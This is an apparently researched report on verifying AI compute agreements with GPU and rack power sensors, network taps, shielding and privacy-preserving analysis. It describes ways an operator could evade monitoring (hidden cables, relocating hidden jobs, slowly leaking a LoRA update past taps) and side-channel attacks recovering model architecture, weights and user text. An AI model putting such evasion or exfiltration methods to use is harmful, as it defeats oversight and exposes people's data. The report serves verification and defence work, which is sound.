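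Even a genuine sensor can miss power that reaches a chip by another route. Baker and colleagues recommend searching for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and comparing the power readings with the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat output.

If a hidden cable bypasses a rack's meter but draws from the building's supply, the building meter will read more than the sum of the meters inside. A hidden generator doesn't create this discrepancy, so the verifier has to look for the generator itself, its fuel or its heat.

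These comparisons are better at finding large violations than small ones. If each server with eight H100s draws 8.48 kilowatts, a rack of four draws about 34 kilowatts and 310 racks draw about 10.5 megawatts. At that scale, a 1% error in comparing the meters could hide three racks, or almost 100 GPUs, and a 5% error in a heat measurement could hide about 15 racks, or nearly 500.

Baker and colleagues propose taking readings either at random times or so often that the operator can't conveniently reduce activity before each one. Inspectors could read the sensors' logs on site with the owner present, as the IAEA does, so the sensors wouldn't need a connection to the outside world.

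### One sensor per chip or per rack?

Baker and colleagues expect that a verifier who wants to keep errors small may need a sensor on every AI chip. They cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, so this could mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be much easier, but less precise.

| | One per GPU | One per rack of 32 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
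| Sensors for 10,000 GPUs | 10,000 | About 310 |
| Sensors for 2 million GPUs | 2 million | 62,500 |
| One H100's share of the measured power, at full load | 100% | About 2% |
| Hidden power that a 10% error could conceal | 70 watts per GPU | 3.4 kilowatts per rack |
| The same, for 10,000 GPUs | 0.7 megawatts | About 1.05 megawatts |

Moving the meter closer to the chip improves the energy estimate less than one might expect, as the last row shows. If every estimate is 10% too high, dividing the total among more meters leaves the same percentage error. The GPU figure is lower only because it excludes the rest of the server. A sensor on each GPU is useful mainly because it can record that chip's signature, which a rack meter mixes with those of 31 others.

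Cost may be the deciding factor. Cankaya expects that a monitoring system would have to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At 1%, the budget for a $30,000 GPU would be $300, which would have to cover the probe, its electronics, a sealed enclosure, installation and inspections. The budget for a rack of 32 such GPUs would be $9,600, which leaves more money for a good instrument.

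A verifier could combine the two by putting a meter on every rack and moving a small number of probes among the GPUs. Suppose the operator secretly trains a model on 100 of its 10,000 GPUs, and the verifier attaches 100 probes at random each day. The chance that at least one probe lands on a training GPU is about 63% each day and 99.9% over a week. But the operator would see where the probes were and could move the hidden job elsewhere within minutes. The verifier would need to conceal which GPUs it was monitoring, perhaps by putting identical enclosures on all of them, and the operator might refuse to accept enclosures with unknown contents.

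### False alarms across 10,000 GPUs

Kimpson's signature check raised one false alarm in 8.35 hours of idling. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would raise about 1,200 false alarms an hour, or almost 29,000 a day, if every GPU behaved alike. With so little data, the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to almost 6,000 an hour. For GPUs generating text, the test was too short to rule out even 63,000 an hour.

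If both sides could tolerate one false alarm a week for the whole site, the false-alarm rate on each GPU would have to fall by a factor of about 200,000. To show with 95% confidence that it had fallen that far, the verifier would need about 5 million GPU-hours without a false alarm, which is three weeks of monitoring the entire site.

Raising the threshold is unlikely to achieve this by itself, since the hidden run that was hardest to detect in the experiment scored only slightly above the current threshold. It may be better to ignore isolated alarms and count the GPUs in alarm at the same time. In Kimpson's recordings, the monitor was in alarm for no more than about 0.1% of idle time, but for 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. At an idle site with 10,000 GPUs, about ten might be in alarm at any moment. An undeclared job on 100 GPUs would raise that number to about 110, even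 if the operator started the job on each GPU at a different time.

Pooling alarms this way makes small violations harder to find, because the alarms from a job on three GPUs would be lost among the false ones. It also assumes that GPUs raise false alarms independently, but a software update could change the signature of the same declared job on thousands of GPUs at once. The operator could announce updates in advance so that the verifier could make new recordings, but a dishonest operator might blame an update for alarms caused by a real violation.

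Digital checks could resolve many of the remaining alarms automatically. If each of 1,200 alarms covered ten seconds of declared work, re-executing that work would take 12,000 GPU-seconds, or three or four similar GPUs working full time. The verifier could also measure the current during re-execution and compare it with the original trace, to help distinguish an unusual but legitimate request from a hidden job running beside it.

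An idle GPU has no work to re-execute, so Cankaya describes a memory challenge instead. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and demands randomly chosen pieces within a short deadline. A GPU whose memory is full has no room for a hidden model. Filling the memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, so the challenge is too slow to run after every brief alarm, but it could confirm a longer shutdown.

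### What happens after an alarm

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspections. An anomaly is an unexpected finding that inspectors must investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone broke the rules. The operator may have made an honest mistake in its declaration or had a good reason to depart from it.

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly serious responses. The verifier would first ask the operator for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the verifier could re-execute more of the work from the suspect GPUs, interview more staff and inspect the racks. After that, the two sides might let the tests reveal more information or allow more people to examine the operator's records. As a last resort, the verifier's own staff could read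 the operator's code, which would give up much of the confidentiality that the system is meant to protect.

In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of the chips during the investigation. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, switching off 10,000 GPUs would cost $480,000 a day, which is a strong reason to require more than a single sensor alarm before making that demand.

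Harack and colleagues describe another way to put pressure on an operator. The system could encrypt a newly trained model with two keys, one held by the operator and one by the verifier. The verifier would withhold its key until the operator had answered its questions. This would give the operator a reason to cooperate quickly, because until it did, it couldn't use a model that may have been very expensive to train.

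The hardest cases are those that remain ambiguous. Cankaya warns that the system will not deter cheating if operators can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but that an agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. The mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction shows the danger of overconfidence. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on a procedure that ends with a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating.

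Disputes over sensor evidence will be harder to resolve than disputes over hashes. Anyone with the data can recheck whether a hash matches, but an unusual current trace may have several explanations, and the conditions that produced it may never recur. Keeping the original traces would at least let both sides reanalyse them. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for unresolved cases, so that an operator can't commit a large violation through a series of small, ambiguous ones.

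### Sensors or network taps?

Cankaya relies mainly on network taps because the rules governments may want are often about what a model does. An agreement might allow only approved models, ban their use for fraud or weapons development, or require them to reason in language that people can read. A verifier would learn little about compliance with such rules from the amount of computation or the share of it that was training. With traffic records, the verifier could identify individual answers and examine them.

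The design includes physical sensors, but Cankaya uses them to detect suspicious radio signals or sounds that might carry data past the taps, not to measure computation. They send the verifier only an alarm.

Such leaks matter because a hidden job is useful only if its results can leave the machine. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep secret transmissions below a few thousand bits a second than to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, sending a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each would take about four years, but sending a LoRA update with 20 million parameters would take less than four days. The limit is therefore much more effective at keeping in a large new model than a small change to an existing one.

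Taps also have practical disadvantages. Baker and colleagues explain that tapping all the traffic between chips would require changes to advanced networking hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the chips. Taps farther from the chips are easier to add but capture less of the traffic. Cankaya would place them around groups of a few hundred chips, which suits inference. A large training run might need a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on much faster internal links. The operator must also be able to explain nearly all the traffic leaving each group, and nobody has shown how practical that is at a working data centre.

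Sensors avoid many of these problems. They don't need to decrypt anything or slow the network, and they can respond to work that sends no data outside the group. But Baker and colleagues caution that monitoring from outside the chip is imprecise and best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computation. The amount they can tolerate may shrink as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

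Harack and colleagues treat sensors as a supplement to digital evidence. They wrote in 2025 that even detailed power data could not reliably identify what a data centre was running. Experiments in 2026 have weakened that claim for single GPUs, but not yet for whole data centres.

Sensors could provide useful evidence for enforcing a simple ban on training without a record of every answer. Enforcing a list of approved models or forbidden uses would require taps or something equally detailed. Using sensors and taps together would also make evasion harder. An operator who trained a small LoRA update and slowly leaked it past the taps would still have to hide the training from a probe on the GPU.

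## What secrets could the sensor data expose?

A verifier's sensors could reveal what kind of model an operator is running, its rough size and when the operator trains. On one data-centre GPU, seven power and temperature readings a second were enough to distinguish several language models. Users' conversations and a model's weights (parameters) look much safer, since no one is known to have used a physical sensor to recover either from a busy data-centre GPU. But an operator may not want to rely on that, because the verifier could be a rival government with instruments permanently attached to the operator's chips.

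The operator faces three risks. The readings may reveal secrets even if the sensor works as agreed. The sensor may contain hidden parts that record or transmit more than the operator agreed to. And someone inside the data centre may smuggle data out by varying power use, sound or radio emissions, which doesn't require the verifier's sensors. This last risk also affects the verifier, because an operator could use the same method to get data past network taps.

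### What researchers have recovered

Researchers have tried to infer a model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. Maia, Xiao and colleagues used a magnetic sensor (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, 2022), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues used the chip's own telemetry (*Energon*, 2025), and Xiao, Feng and colleagues used an antenna several metres away (*Peering Inside the Black-Box*, early 2026). *Kraken* describes experiments aimed at extracting a model's weights. Ding, Xu and colleagues tried to reconstruct users' text (*MoEcho*, 2025), as did Nuriyev and Kulp (*Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, 2026).

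| Secret | Study | Chip | Signal | Distance and access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Maia and colleagues | GPUs | Physical: magnetic sensor | On the power cable, inside the computer | Layer details, including for a 101-layer image model |
| Architecture | Chaudhuri and colleagues | NVIDIA A40 | Software: power and temperature telemetry | Ordinary user account on the same GPU | Model family 89% of the time on average |
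| Architecture | Xiao and colleagues | Five consumer GPUs | Physical: antenna | Up to 6 metres, even through walls | 97.6% accuracy for layers, 94.0% for their settings |
| Weights | *Kraken*, close range | NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano | Physical: electromagnetic probe | Almost touching the chip, with chosen inputs | All 288 weights in one layer |
| Weights | *Kraken*, long range | NVIDIA RTX 4090 | Physical: antenna | 1 metre, through glass, with known inputs | One of three tested weights |
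| User text | Ding and colleagues | NVIDIA RTX A6000 and an AMD processor | Software: traces of hardware activity | A program on the same machine | 82.5% of reply tokens on the GPU, 92.8% on the processor |
| User text | Nuriyev and Kulp | None | None: a complete record of the model's internal choices | Assumed | 91.2% of tokens in 32-token passages |

A model's architecture seems to be the easiest secret to recover. A rival who knows it can build a closer imitation of the model and use the imitation to find inputs that fool the original. Keeping the verifier's sensors away from the chips may not protect the architecture, since Xiao and colleagues describe a receiver small enough for a visitor to carry past the chips' room in a backpack.

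The study by Chaudhuri and colleagues is the most relevant to verification because it used seven readings a second, slightly fewer than the ten or so a practical rack meter would take. They ran eight published language models and recorded each run for two minutes, which gave 840 readings of power and 840 of temperature. After identifying the model's family, their classifier also picked the right version every time in the two families they tested. Running other jobs on the same GPU hardly reduced its accuracy. However, the classifier only had to choose from a short list of models included in its training data, and picking one of eight takes just three bits of information. It could not name a secret new model that wasn't on the list, although the model's power use might still give some indication of its size.

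The telemetry results are also encouraging for verifiers. Kimpson did not test whether a signature check would detect a GPU serving an undeclared model, but these results suggest that it might, at least when the models differ greatly in size. However, if a verifier can use a signal to confirm which model is running, anyone else who sees that signal can identify the model too.

Weights are worth much more than architecture, because someone who copies them has the finished model, but they are also much harder to recover. The close-range experiment in *Kraken* worked on a tiny two-layer image network. The long-range one used a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, but tested only three of its roughly one billion weights. For each weight, the researchers assumed they knew seven of its neighbours and ranked 5,106 possible values. The correct values for the three weights ranked first, fifth and twelfth.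 This took two million recordings, and the researchers don't consider it practical yet. A model fine-tuned with LoRA may be more exposed, because a thief who already has the public base model needs only the small set of weights that changed.

Users' text can leak because many current language models use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer contains smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, depending on the text. In gpt-oss-20b, the model that Nuriyev and Kulp studied, each of the 24 layers uses 4 of its 32 experts for each token, so there are 35,960 possible combinations per layer, or about 15 bits of information. Because the model uses some combinations more often than others, the researchers put the total across all layers at no more than 206 bits per token. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes fewer than 18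 bits. Even an imperfect record of the choices could therefore reveal the text, and the researchers could still recover some of it after replacing part of the record with random choices.

No one has published a way to get such a record with a physical sensor. Nuriyev and Kulp consider it plausible, but they started from a perfect record rather than trying to obtain one from a chip. Ding and colleagues obtained one using software on the same machine. They also inferred details of users' prompts, such as a patient's illness, with 99.8% success when the prompt followed a known template. For short, freely written prompts, they picked the right illness from a list of 116 only 56.5% of the time, even with a perfect record of how many tokens each expert had handled. Guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time.

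Physical measurements have recovered private inputs from simpler chips, according to *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026). That study examines whether measurements of small embedded devices could also reveal if a particular record was in a model's training data. An AI company might care about this if, for example, it had trained on confidential medical files.

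### Would this work on a busy data-centre GPU?

A GPU in a commercial service usually processes many users' requests together, which mixes their signals. The published experiments mostly avoided this problem. *Kraken*, for example, filled each batch with copies of the same input in its long-range tests.

Batching should make expert choices much less revealing. If each token uses k of M experts, and the choices are random and independent, the share of experts in use when n users each generate a token is

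1 − (1 − k/M)ⁿ

DeepSeek-V2 Lite, the main model that Ding and colleagues tested, uses 6 of 64 experts in each layer for each token. With one user, about 9% of the experts are active, and an observer who knows which ones can infer a lot about the token. With 32 users, about 96% are active, so the list of active experts reveals very little about any one user. An observer who could count how many tokens each expert handled would learn more, but mainly about the mixture of requests. Someone using a service late at night, when it has few other users, would have much less protection.

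Large models often spread their experts over several GPUs, which could help an eavesdropper. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that the observer might then only need to notice which GPU was active. If one GPU held all the experts in a layer, a probe on it might struggle to tell them apart, because they are normally the same size. Probes on every GPU would show the pattern of activity more directly. The arrangement that gives a verifier the best signatures could therefore also expose the most text. A rack meter would instead blend the GPUs' signals together.

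A verifier would also have advantages that the researchers lacked. A permanent sensor could record every decode step, and a GPU that completes 50 a second would produce two million recordings in less than half a day. The verifier could send the model its own prompts, and it might know the inputs to any work that it re-executed. Isolating those inputs would be harder. The long-range experiment in *Kraken* averaged 500 recordings of each input, but on a busy service most such recordings would also capture other people's requests.

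The lack of a published attack on an H200 is only weak evidence that the chip is safe. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the AI policy institute IAPS, says that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks and that secret chip designs make the problem hard for independent researchers to study. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, found that security research had concentrated on GPUs and paid little attention to alternatives such as Google's TPUs. Intelligence agencies could also have found attacks that they keep secret.

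### How much information could the readings hold?

An operator can limit its exposure without predicting every possible attack, because a sensor can't reveal more information than its readings contain. If each reading has 16 bits, or two bytes, the amount of data per day is

readings per second × 2 bytes × 86,400 seconds

The table compares this with the size of two things a thief might want. One is a LoRA update with 20 million parameters, which takes up 40 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. The other is the weights of one of the most advanced models, which the table assumes take up one terabyte because IAPS describes such weights as terabyte-scale.

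| Readings per second | Data per sensor per day | Shortest time to carry a LoRA update | Shortest time to carry one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.7 terabytes | 2 seconds | 14 hours |
| 200,000 | 35 gigabytes | 100 seconds | 29 days |
| 2 | 350 kilobytes | 116 days | About 7,900 years |

These figures are ceilings on leakage, not estimates of it. Much of any real trace is noise or repetition. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives a tighter limit on how much information a noisy signal can carry:

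C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies the signal covers, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If the useful part of a GPU's current lies below 20 kHz and is 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, the capacity is about 20,000 × 10, or 200,000 bits per second. That is about 2.2 gigabytes a day, roughly 800 times less than the raw data from a 10 MHz probe. To leak that much, the chip would have to encode data in its current as efficiently as possible. A chip doing ordinary work doesn't encode data this way, so it should leak far less.

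The slowest sensor in the table produces too little data to copy a large model in any useful time, or to record the text a busy service generates. Its two readings a second total 32 bits, enough to encode fewer than two tokens, while a GPU serving many users may generate thousands of tokens a second. Even compressed, that text would far exceed the sensor's output.

However, a 256-bit encryption key would fit in just 16 readings. A GPU's power use would not normally reveal a key, but the ceiling alone can't rule it out. Business secrets are a more realistic concern. It takes only 25 bits to record when a training run started, to the nearest second in a year, and a slow meter might show this almost immediately. Over several months, the same meter could show how long each run lasted, how often it crashed and when customer demand peaked. A competitor could use that to guess when a new model was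 coming out.

Taking readings less often also loses the fine detail that some attacks depend on. The close-range probe in *Kraken* took about 22 readings per clock cycle. At the same clock speed, a 10 MHz probe takes one reading every 92 cycles, and a 200 kHz probe one every 4,600. But limiting the sampling rate may not be enough. The antenna in the long-range experiment took only four million readings a second, fewer than Gargiulo and Kulp took with their current probe, because the receiver was tuned to a narrow band of the chip's radio emissions. An agreement would therefore have to restrict which frequencies a sensor can pick up as well as how often it takes readings.

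An operator could reasonably refuse a 10 MHz recording, since the detectors from Kimpson and from Gargiulo and Kulp both work at 200,000 samples a second or fewer. For a rack or building meter, the operator could insist on about two readings a second, the rate that the simulated detector of training runs needed.

### A sensor with hidden functions

These limits offer little protection if the sensor secretly records more than it reports. Gargiulo and Kulp's first recordings, for example, were sampled at 500 times the rate the signature check needs. An operator who saw only the official readings could not tell whether the device was also saving a copy at a higher sampling rate. A hidden one-terabyte memory card could hold 14 hours of readings at 10 MHz, or almost a month at 200 kHz, for an inspector to collect on the next visit.

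A sensor might also contain a microphone or a radio transmitter, or attack the operator's network if connected to it. A sensor in the path of the current could cut the power. IAPS warns that attackers may tamper with cables, cooling and power equipment before a data centre installs them, and a verification scheme would add more such equipment, supplied or approved by a rival.

A simple analogue filter between the coil and the recorder could remove some of the danger. It would block everything above the agreed frequency, so even a recorder secretly designed to capture more would receive only the slow part of the signal. The operator could test the filter by feeding in signals of known frequency and checking what came out, without having to understand the recorder's software. The verifier would want to inspect it too, in case it blocked the signs of training. The filter would also prevent the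 aliasing that affected Kimpson's recordings.

The filter would not stop a hidden microphone or radio, so the two sides would still need the shared designs and random tear-downs that Baker and colleagues recommend. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests another safeguard. The manufacturer could seal a device's electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles and record the particles' positions. Anyone who later opened or replaced the device would find it hard to reproduce the pattern. But the resin would not protect against a component hidden during manufacture.

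### Smuggling data out through physical emissions

Network taps can show what a data centre is doing only if almost all communication passes through them. An operator could try to bypass them by hiding a transmitter or making ordinary components emit a coded signal. It might do this to coordinate undeclared training between groups of chips, or to send a hidden model's answers to users. A spy could use the same methods to steal the operator's data.

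MIRI's proposal, published in May 2026, lists possible ways out for data. Data could travel as radio waves or light, as sound through air, metal or cooling water, or as electrical signals along power cables and pipes. Someone could also hide an optical fibre or carry out a memory stick. Some of these routes are fast. In one experiment the proposal cites, researchers used a computer's ordinary memory chips to send 100,000 bits a second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. Heat and slow magnetic fields carry so little data that the proposal doesn't call for blocking them.

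Like Cankaya's design, the proposal aims only to keep smuggling below a few thousand bits a second. Weakening the signal or adding noise can do this, because both lower a channel's capacity under the Shannon–Hartley theorem. A hidden signal 10 kHz wide on a power cable can carry up to 10,000 bits a second if it is as strong as the noise, but only about 144 if filters and added noise leave it at 1% of the noise.

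MIRI's example design puts a metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, with filters on the power cables and gaps or dampers to interrupt sound. Inside, the verifier would generate radio noise and listen for signals that shouldn't be there. To hear them, the verifier could subtract its own noise from what it receives or briefly pause the noise at moments the operator can't predict. Inspectors would also look for hidden transmitters and take some of the hardware apart.

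The parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or roughly 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks inside. That excludes guards and inspections, which could cost more, since destroying ten racks to examine them would cost tens of millions of dollars. The estimate is preliminary because it comes from a three-week study, and the price of the power filters is especially uncertain. The proposal recommends that countries build a prototype and try to defeat it before relying on the design.

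Shielding would also protect the operator. According to *Kraken*, metal shielding would stop the leakage the researchers measured from a distance, and it should make eavesdropping from a corridor much harder. But it wouldn't stop a probe the verifier had installed inside the enclosure.

Shielding and verification sensors could interfere with each other. Radio noise might drown out the signal an antenna needs to measure the chips' clock speed, unless the verifier could subtract the noise accurately enough. The power filters should cause less trouble for a rack meter. Commercial filters typically let through frequencies up to a few kilohertz, so the rhythm of a training run, at around one cycle a second, would still reach a meter outside the enclosure, but a fast current probe, which measures higher frequencies, would have to go inside.

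Any sensor inside the facility needs a way to send its readings out, and a spy could exploit it. If the spy installed software on the operator's chips, the software could vary the power draw in a coded pattern, and the verifier's probe would record the message. MIRI cites an experiment in which software alone sent 1,000 bits a second along a power line this way. At that speed, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. A sensor limited to two 16-bit readings a second could carry at most 32 bits a second, so sending the same key would take at least eight seconds.

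If an operator limited the sensor readings leaving an eight-rack enclosure to 5,000 bits a second, the sensors could together send about 310 readings a second. With 72 GPUs in each rack, that is roughly one reading per GPU every two seconds, which is far too few for a signature check. The verifier would have to analyse the fast readings inside the enclosure and send out only the results.

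## How can sensor data be analysed without exposing secrets?

An operator can keep most of its secrets if the sensors record no more detail than the verifier needs, a computer inside the data centre analyses the readings, and only a short answer leaves the building. Each step limits what the verifier can do, often by making it impossible to re-examine the evidence. Researchers have tested coarser readings on recordings of AI work, but nobody is known to have built the whole system. The best-developed precedents come from nuclear warhead inspections and research on household electricity meters.

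| Measure | What it hides | What detection it costs | What each side must trust | Tested on AI traces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | Fast detail | Little for ordinary training, unknown for disguised training | Both: the filter | Yes, on one H200 |
| Summing over many chips | What each GPU is doing | Small hidden jobs | Both: the meter | In simulation |
| Added noise | Any one GPU's contribution | Jobs as small as those the noise protects | Both: the source of the noise | No |
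| On-site analysis with a pass-or-fail answer | The trace | Later re-analysis, if the device erases the trace | Both: the device | Only the classifiers, not a sealed device |
| Trusted cluster | Everything except the agreed results | Little | Operator: its guards; verifier: its machines | No |
| Cryptographic proof or joint computation | The trace | Little in principle, but it may be too slow for fast traces | Both: the sensor | No |

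### Coarser readings

The simplest way to protect a detail is never to record it. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept one reading in 256, their classifier lost only two percentage points of accuracy. That still left about 38,000 readings a second, 19,000 times as many as the building meter needs in simulations by Kimpson and colleagues. The building meter needs fewer readings because it is used to answer a much narrower question.

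| Readings per second | Location | Question the data can answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | One GPU | Is it training, doing inference or doing non-AI work? | 96.6% accuracy |
| 38,000 | One GPU | The same | 94.6% accuracy, ordinary work only |
| 2 | Building | Is a large, synchronised training run under way? | Nearly all simulated runs detected |
| 1 | Building | The same, but unreliably | About a third of simulated runs detected |
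| One every 15 minutes | Building | How much energy did the site use, and has it shut down? | Simple arithmetic |

The lowest useful sampling rate for a single GPU may be well below 38,000 readings a second. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases of training differ most clearly below 200 Hz. About 400 readings a second could capture those differences, but they did not test rates that low, and their probe misses signals below 34 Hz.

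They also tested the thinned recordings only on ordinary work, so the effect on detecting disguised training is unknown. Their rule for catching diluted LoRA distinguishes an idle GPU from an optimizer update partly by the idle GPU's high-frequency noise and steady tone at 500 kHz. A sensor that took 38,000 readings a second could not record anything above 19 kHz, so it would miss the tone. The remaining noise might be enough to tell the two apart, but a verifier should check before agreeing to the limit.

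Gargiulo and Kulp recorded at full speed and thinned the data afterwards in software. An inspector who did this would briefly hold the full trace, so an operator would want an analogue filter to remove rapid changes in the signal before anything is stored. In a rack meter, a circuit that averages power over half a second would do this.

Filtering in hardware is irreversible. If someone later discovered a disguise visible only at 100 kHz, the old recordings would be useless for finding it, and the verifier would have to refit every sensor.

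### Lessons from household meters

Electricity companies faced a similar problem when they began installing smart meters, which report a home's electricity use at short intervals. *DREAM* (2012), a proposal for private metering, explains that detailed readings can identify appliances such as refrigerators and water heaters. *The Influence of Differential Privacy on Short Term Electric Load Forecasting* (2018) cites work by Greveler and colleagues, who showed that such readings could reveal which television programme someone was watching. Yet the company often needs only the neighbourhood's total.

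One solution is to let the company see only the sum of the readings. In a simple version, two meters share a secret random number. One adds it to its reading and the other subtracts it. Each reading then looks random, but the random number cancels out when the company adds the readings together.

Masking could be useful in data centres where every rack has its own battery, because the verifier then needs a meter inside each rack. If pairs of meters masked their readings with random numbers that cancel in the total, the verifier could recover how the whole site's power draw varies without seeing any rack's trace. The meters would have to take their readings at the same moment, because a half-second delay could make one rack's rise cancel another's fall. The scheme would also have to cope with broken meters, whose random numbers would no longer cancel. DREAM is designed to tolerate both failed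 and dishonest meters.

A sum may still reveal too much if the company already knows what most of the households used. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise to the result. It guarantees that the result would be almost as likely if any one household's data were different. Formally, if D and D′ are two sets of data that differ in one household, then for every possible set of results S,

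P(result in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, given D′)

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. When ε is 0, the result reveals nothing about any household, and larger values allow more to leak. A common method adds noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the largest change one household could make to the result, divided by ε.

For a data centre, the "household" could be one GPU rated at 700 watts. With ε equal to 1, the noise would typically be about 990 watts. That is 7% of the power of a rack of 32 GPUs that average 420 watts each, but only 0.02% of the power of 10,000 such GPUs.

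However, every extra reading reveals a little more, so the verifier has to divide the total ε among the readings. With the simplest accounting, 600 readings over five minutes would each need 600 times as much noise, or about 590 kilowatts. The rhythm of 10,000 GPUs training in step would probably still be visible, because it moves total power by 2.8 megawatts in each direction. Protecting a whole day of readings this way would take about 170 megawatts of noise on each one, enough to hide every signal. Better accounting methods need less noise, but a verifier who watches for months will still have to choose between weaker privacy and less data.

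Differential privacy also limits detection. A detector with false-alarm probability α can catch a hidden job on one GPU with a probability of at most e^ε × α. With ε equal to 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, that limit is 2.7% for any detector. For a job on k GPUs, the limit is e^(kε) × α. With the same values, this exceeds 100% once k reaches five, so the guarantee no longer rules out reliable detection. Differential privacy could therefore suit an agreement that only restricts large training runs, but not one that bans fine-tuning on a single GPU.

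The operator and the verifier would also disagree about who should generate the noise. An operator could choose noise that cancels the rhythm of a training run, and a verifier who knew the noise in advance could subtract it. Each meter could instead contribute a small share. *The Influence of Differential Privacy on Short Term Electric Load Forecasting* describes such a scheme, in which the shares add up to the required noise and no single meter holds the total. It would work only if both sides trusted most of the meters.

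A household can also hide its habits by using a battery that charges and discharges to smooth its demand. *Differential Privacy Techniques for Cyber Physical Systems* (2018), a survey of the field, covers schemes that combine this with differential privacy. In a data centre, the same technique would hide a training run from a building meter, so a verifier would have good reason to reject it as a privacy measure, even if the operator's motives were innocent.

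Unlike a household, which doesn't mind revealing its neighbourhood's total, an AI company may also consider its own total a secret, because it shows when a large training run starts and stops. Neither summing the readings nor adding noise that hides one GPU at a time would protect that total.

Still, smart-meter research offers a way to quantify the compromise. *Privacy Preserving in Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) derives mathematical limits on how accurately someone could recognise appliances after a given amount of noise is added. No one appears to have derived similar limits for recognising AI workloads.

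### Releasing an answer instead of a trace

A verifier often needs only a decision based on the readings, not the readings themselves. A small computer next to the sensor could calculate the features, run the classifier and erase the readings. This would take little computing power, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier uses only 30 numbers for each five-second recording.

The table shows the most data that could leave the data centre each day for one GPU, assuming each reading, feature or score takes 16 bits.

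| What leaves the site | Maximum per GPU per day | What the verifier could still change later |
|---|---|---|
| 38,000 readings a second | 6.6 gigabytes | The whole analysis |
| 30 features every five seconds | 1 megabyte | The classifier |
| One score every five minutes | 576 bytes | The alarm threshold |
| Pass or fail every five minutes | 288 bits | Nothing |
| Pass or fail once a day | 1 bit | Nothing |

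A pass-or-fail answer for each five-minute period discloses at most 288 bits a day per GPU. For 10,000 GPUs, that is at most 360 kilobytes a day, about as much as one meter produces by taking two readings a second.

The answers would normally disclose far less than this, because nearly all of them would be the same. If a fraction p of the answers are alarms, and they occur independently, each answer carries on average

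H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. With alarms 1% of the time, that is 0.08 bits per answer, or 23 bits a day. A spy who used the alarms to send out an encryption key would have to trigger them about half the time, which both sides would notice.

One-bit answers can still expose secrets if the verifier chooses the questions. Suppose the computer keeps a trace and answers any pass-or-fail test the verifier sends. The verifier could ask whether the GPU's average power was above 350 watts, then, if it was, whether it was above 525, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten answers would determine the average power to within a watt. A more elaborate series of questions could extract the model's type or size, or anything else the trace contains.

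The operator would therefore want both sides to approve the test before the recording starts, and to count every later test of the same trace against an agreed limit. These restrictions would make it harder for verifiers to catch cheating by re-examining old traces with new software. Cankaya wants verifiers to be able to do this with network records, because a cheating operator would then have to anticipate methods that don't exist yet, and the same reasoning applies to sensor traces.

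An operator that has to approve the test also learns exactly what it has to evade. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which both sides examine some details of the verification methods while others stay confidential. For sensor data, an operator might reasonably accept a secret test only if it ran rarely and returned a single bit.

Even a fixed test can leak secrets over time. At a site where some training is allowed, a device that reported every five minutes whether training was under way would reveal the company's schedule. The verifier could ask for less frequent answers, and Kimpson and colleagues' method for combining a day's observations suits this well. The device could keep the running total of evidence private and report once a day whether the total had crossed the alarm threshold. This would not reduce the chance of detecting a violation over the day, but the verifier might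 learn of it up to 24 hours later.

The form of the answer also needs limits. If a device could report at any millisecond within a second, the timing alone could carry almost 10 bits, so the device should send reports at fixed times. A missing report can also convey information. Cankaya points out that a malicious device could leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a fault, and proposes that the two sides agree how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

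### What warhead inspectors learned

Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on this problem since the 1980s, because a detector that measures a warhead's radiation also collects secrets about its design. Their solution is an information barrier, a sealed system that analyses the measurement and usually displays only "yes" or "no".

Several working systems exist. Yan and Glaser describe a 2000 demonstration at Los Alamos in which American scientists showed Russian officials a device that checked six properties of plutonium. A Russian system demonstrated in 2009 checked whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than two kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of two of its isotopes was below 0.1. In the same month, Britain and Norway tested two jointly designed prototypes during a mock inspection, according to a report by the UK-Norway Initiative (2010). The prototypes measured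 harmless radioactive sources instead of plutonium, but they showed that a country with nuclear weapons and one without could develop a barrier together.

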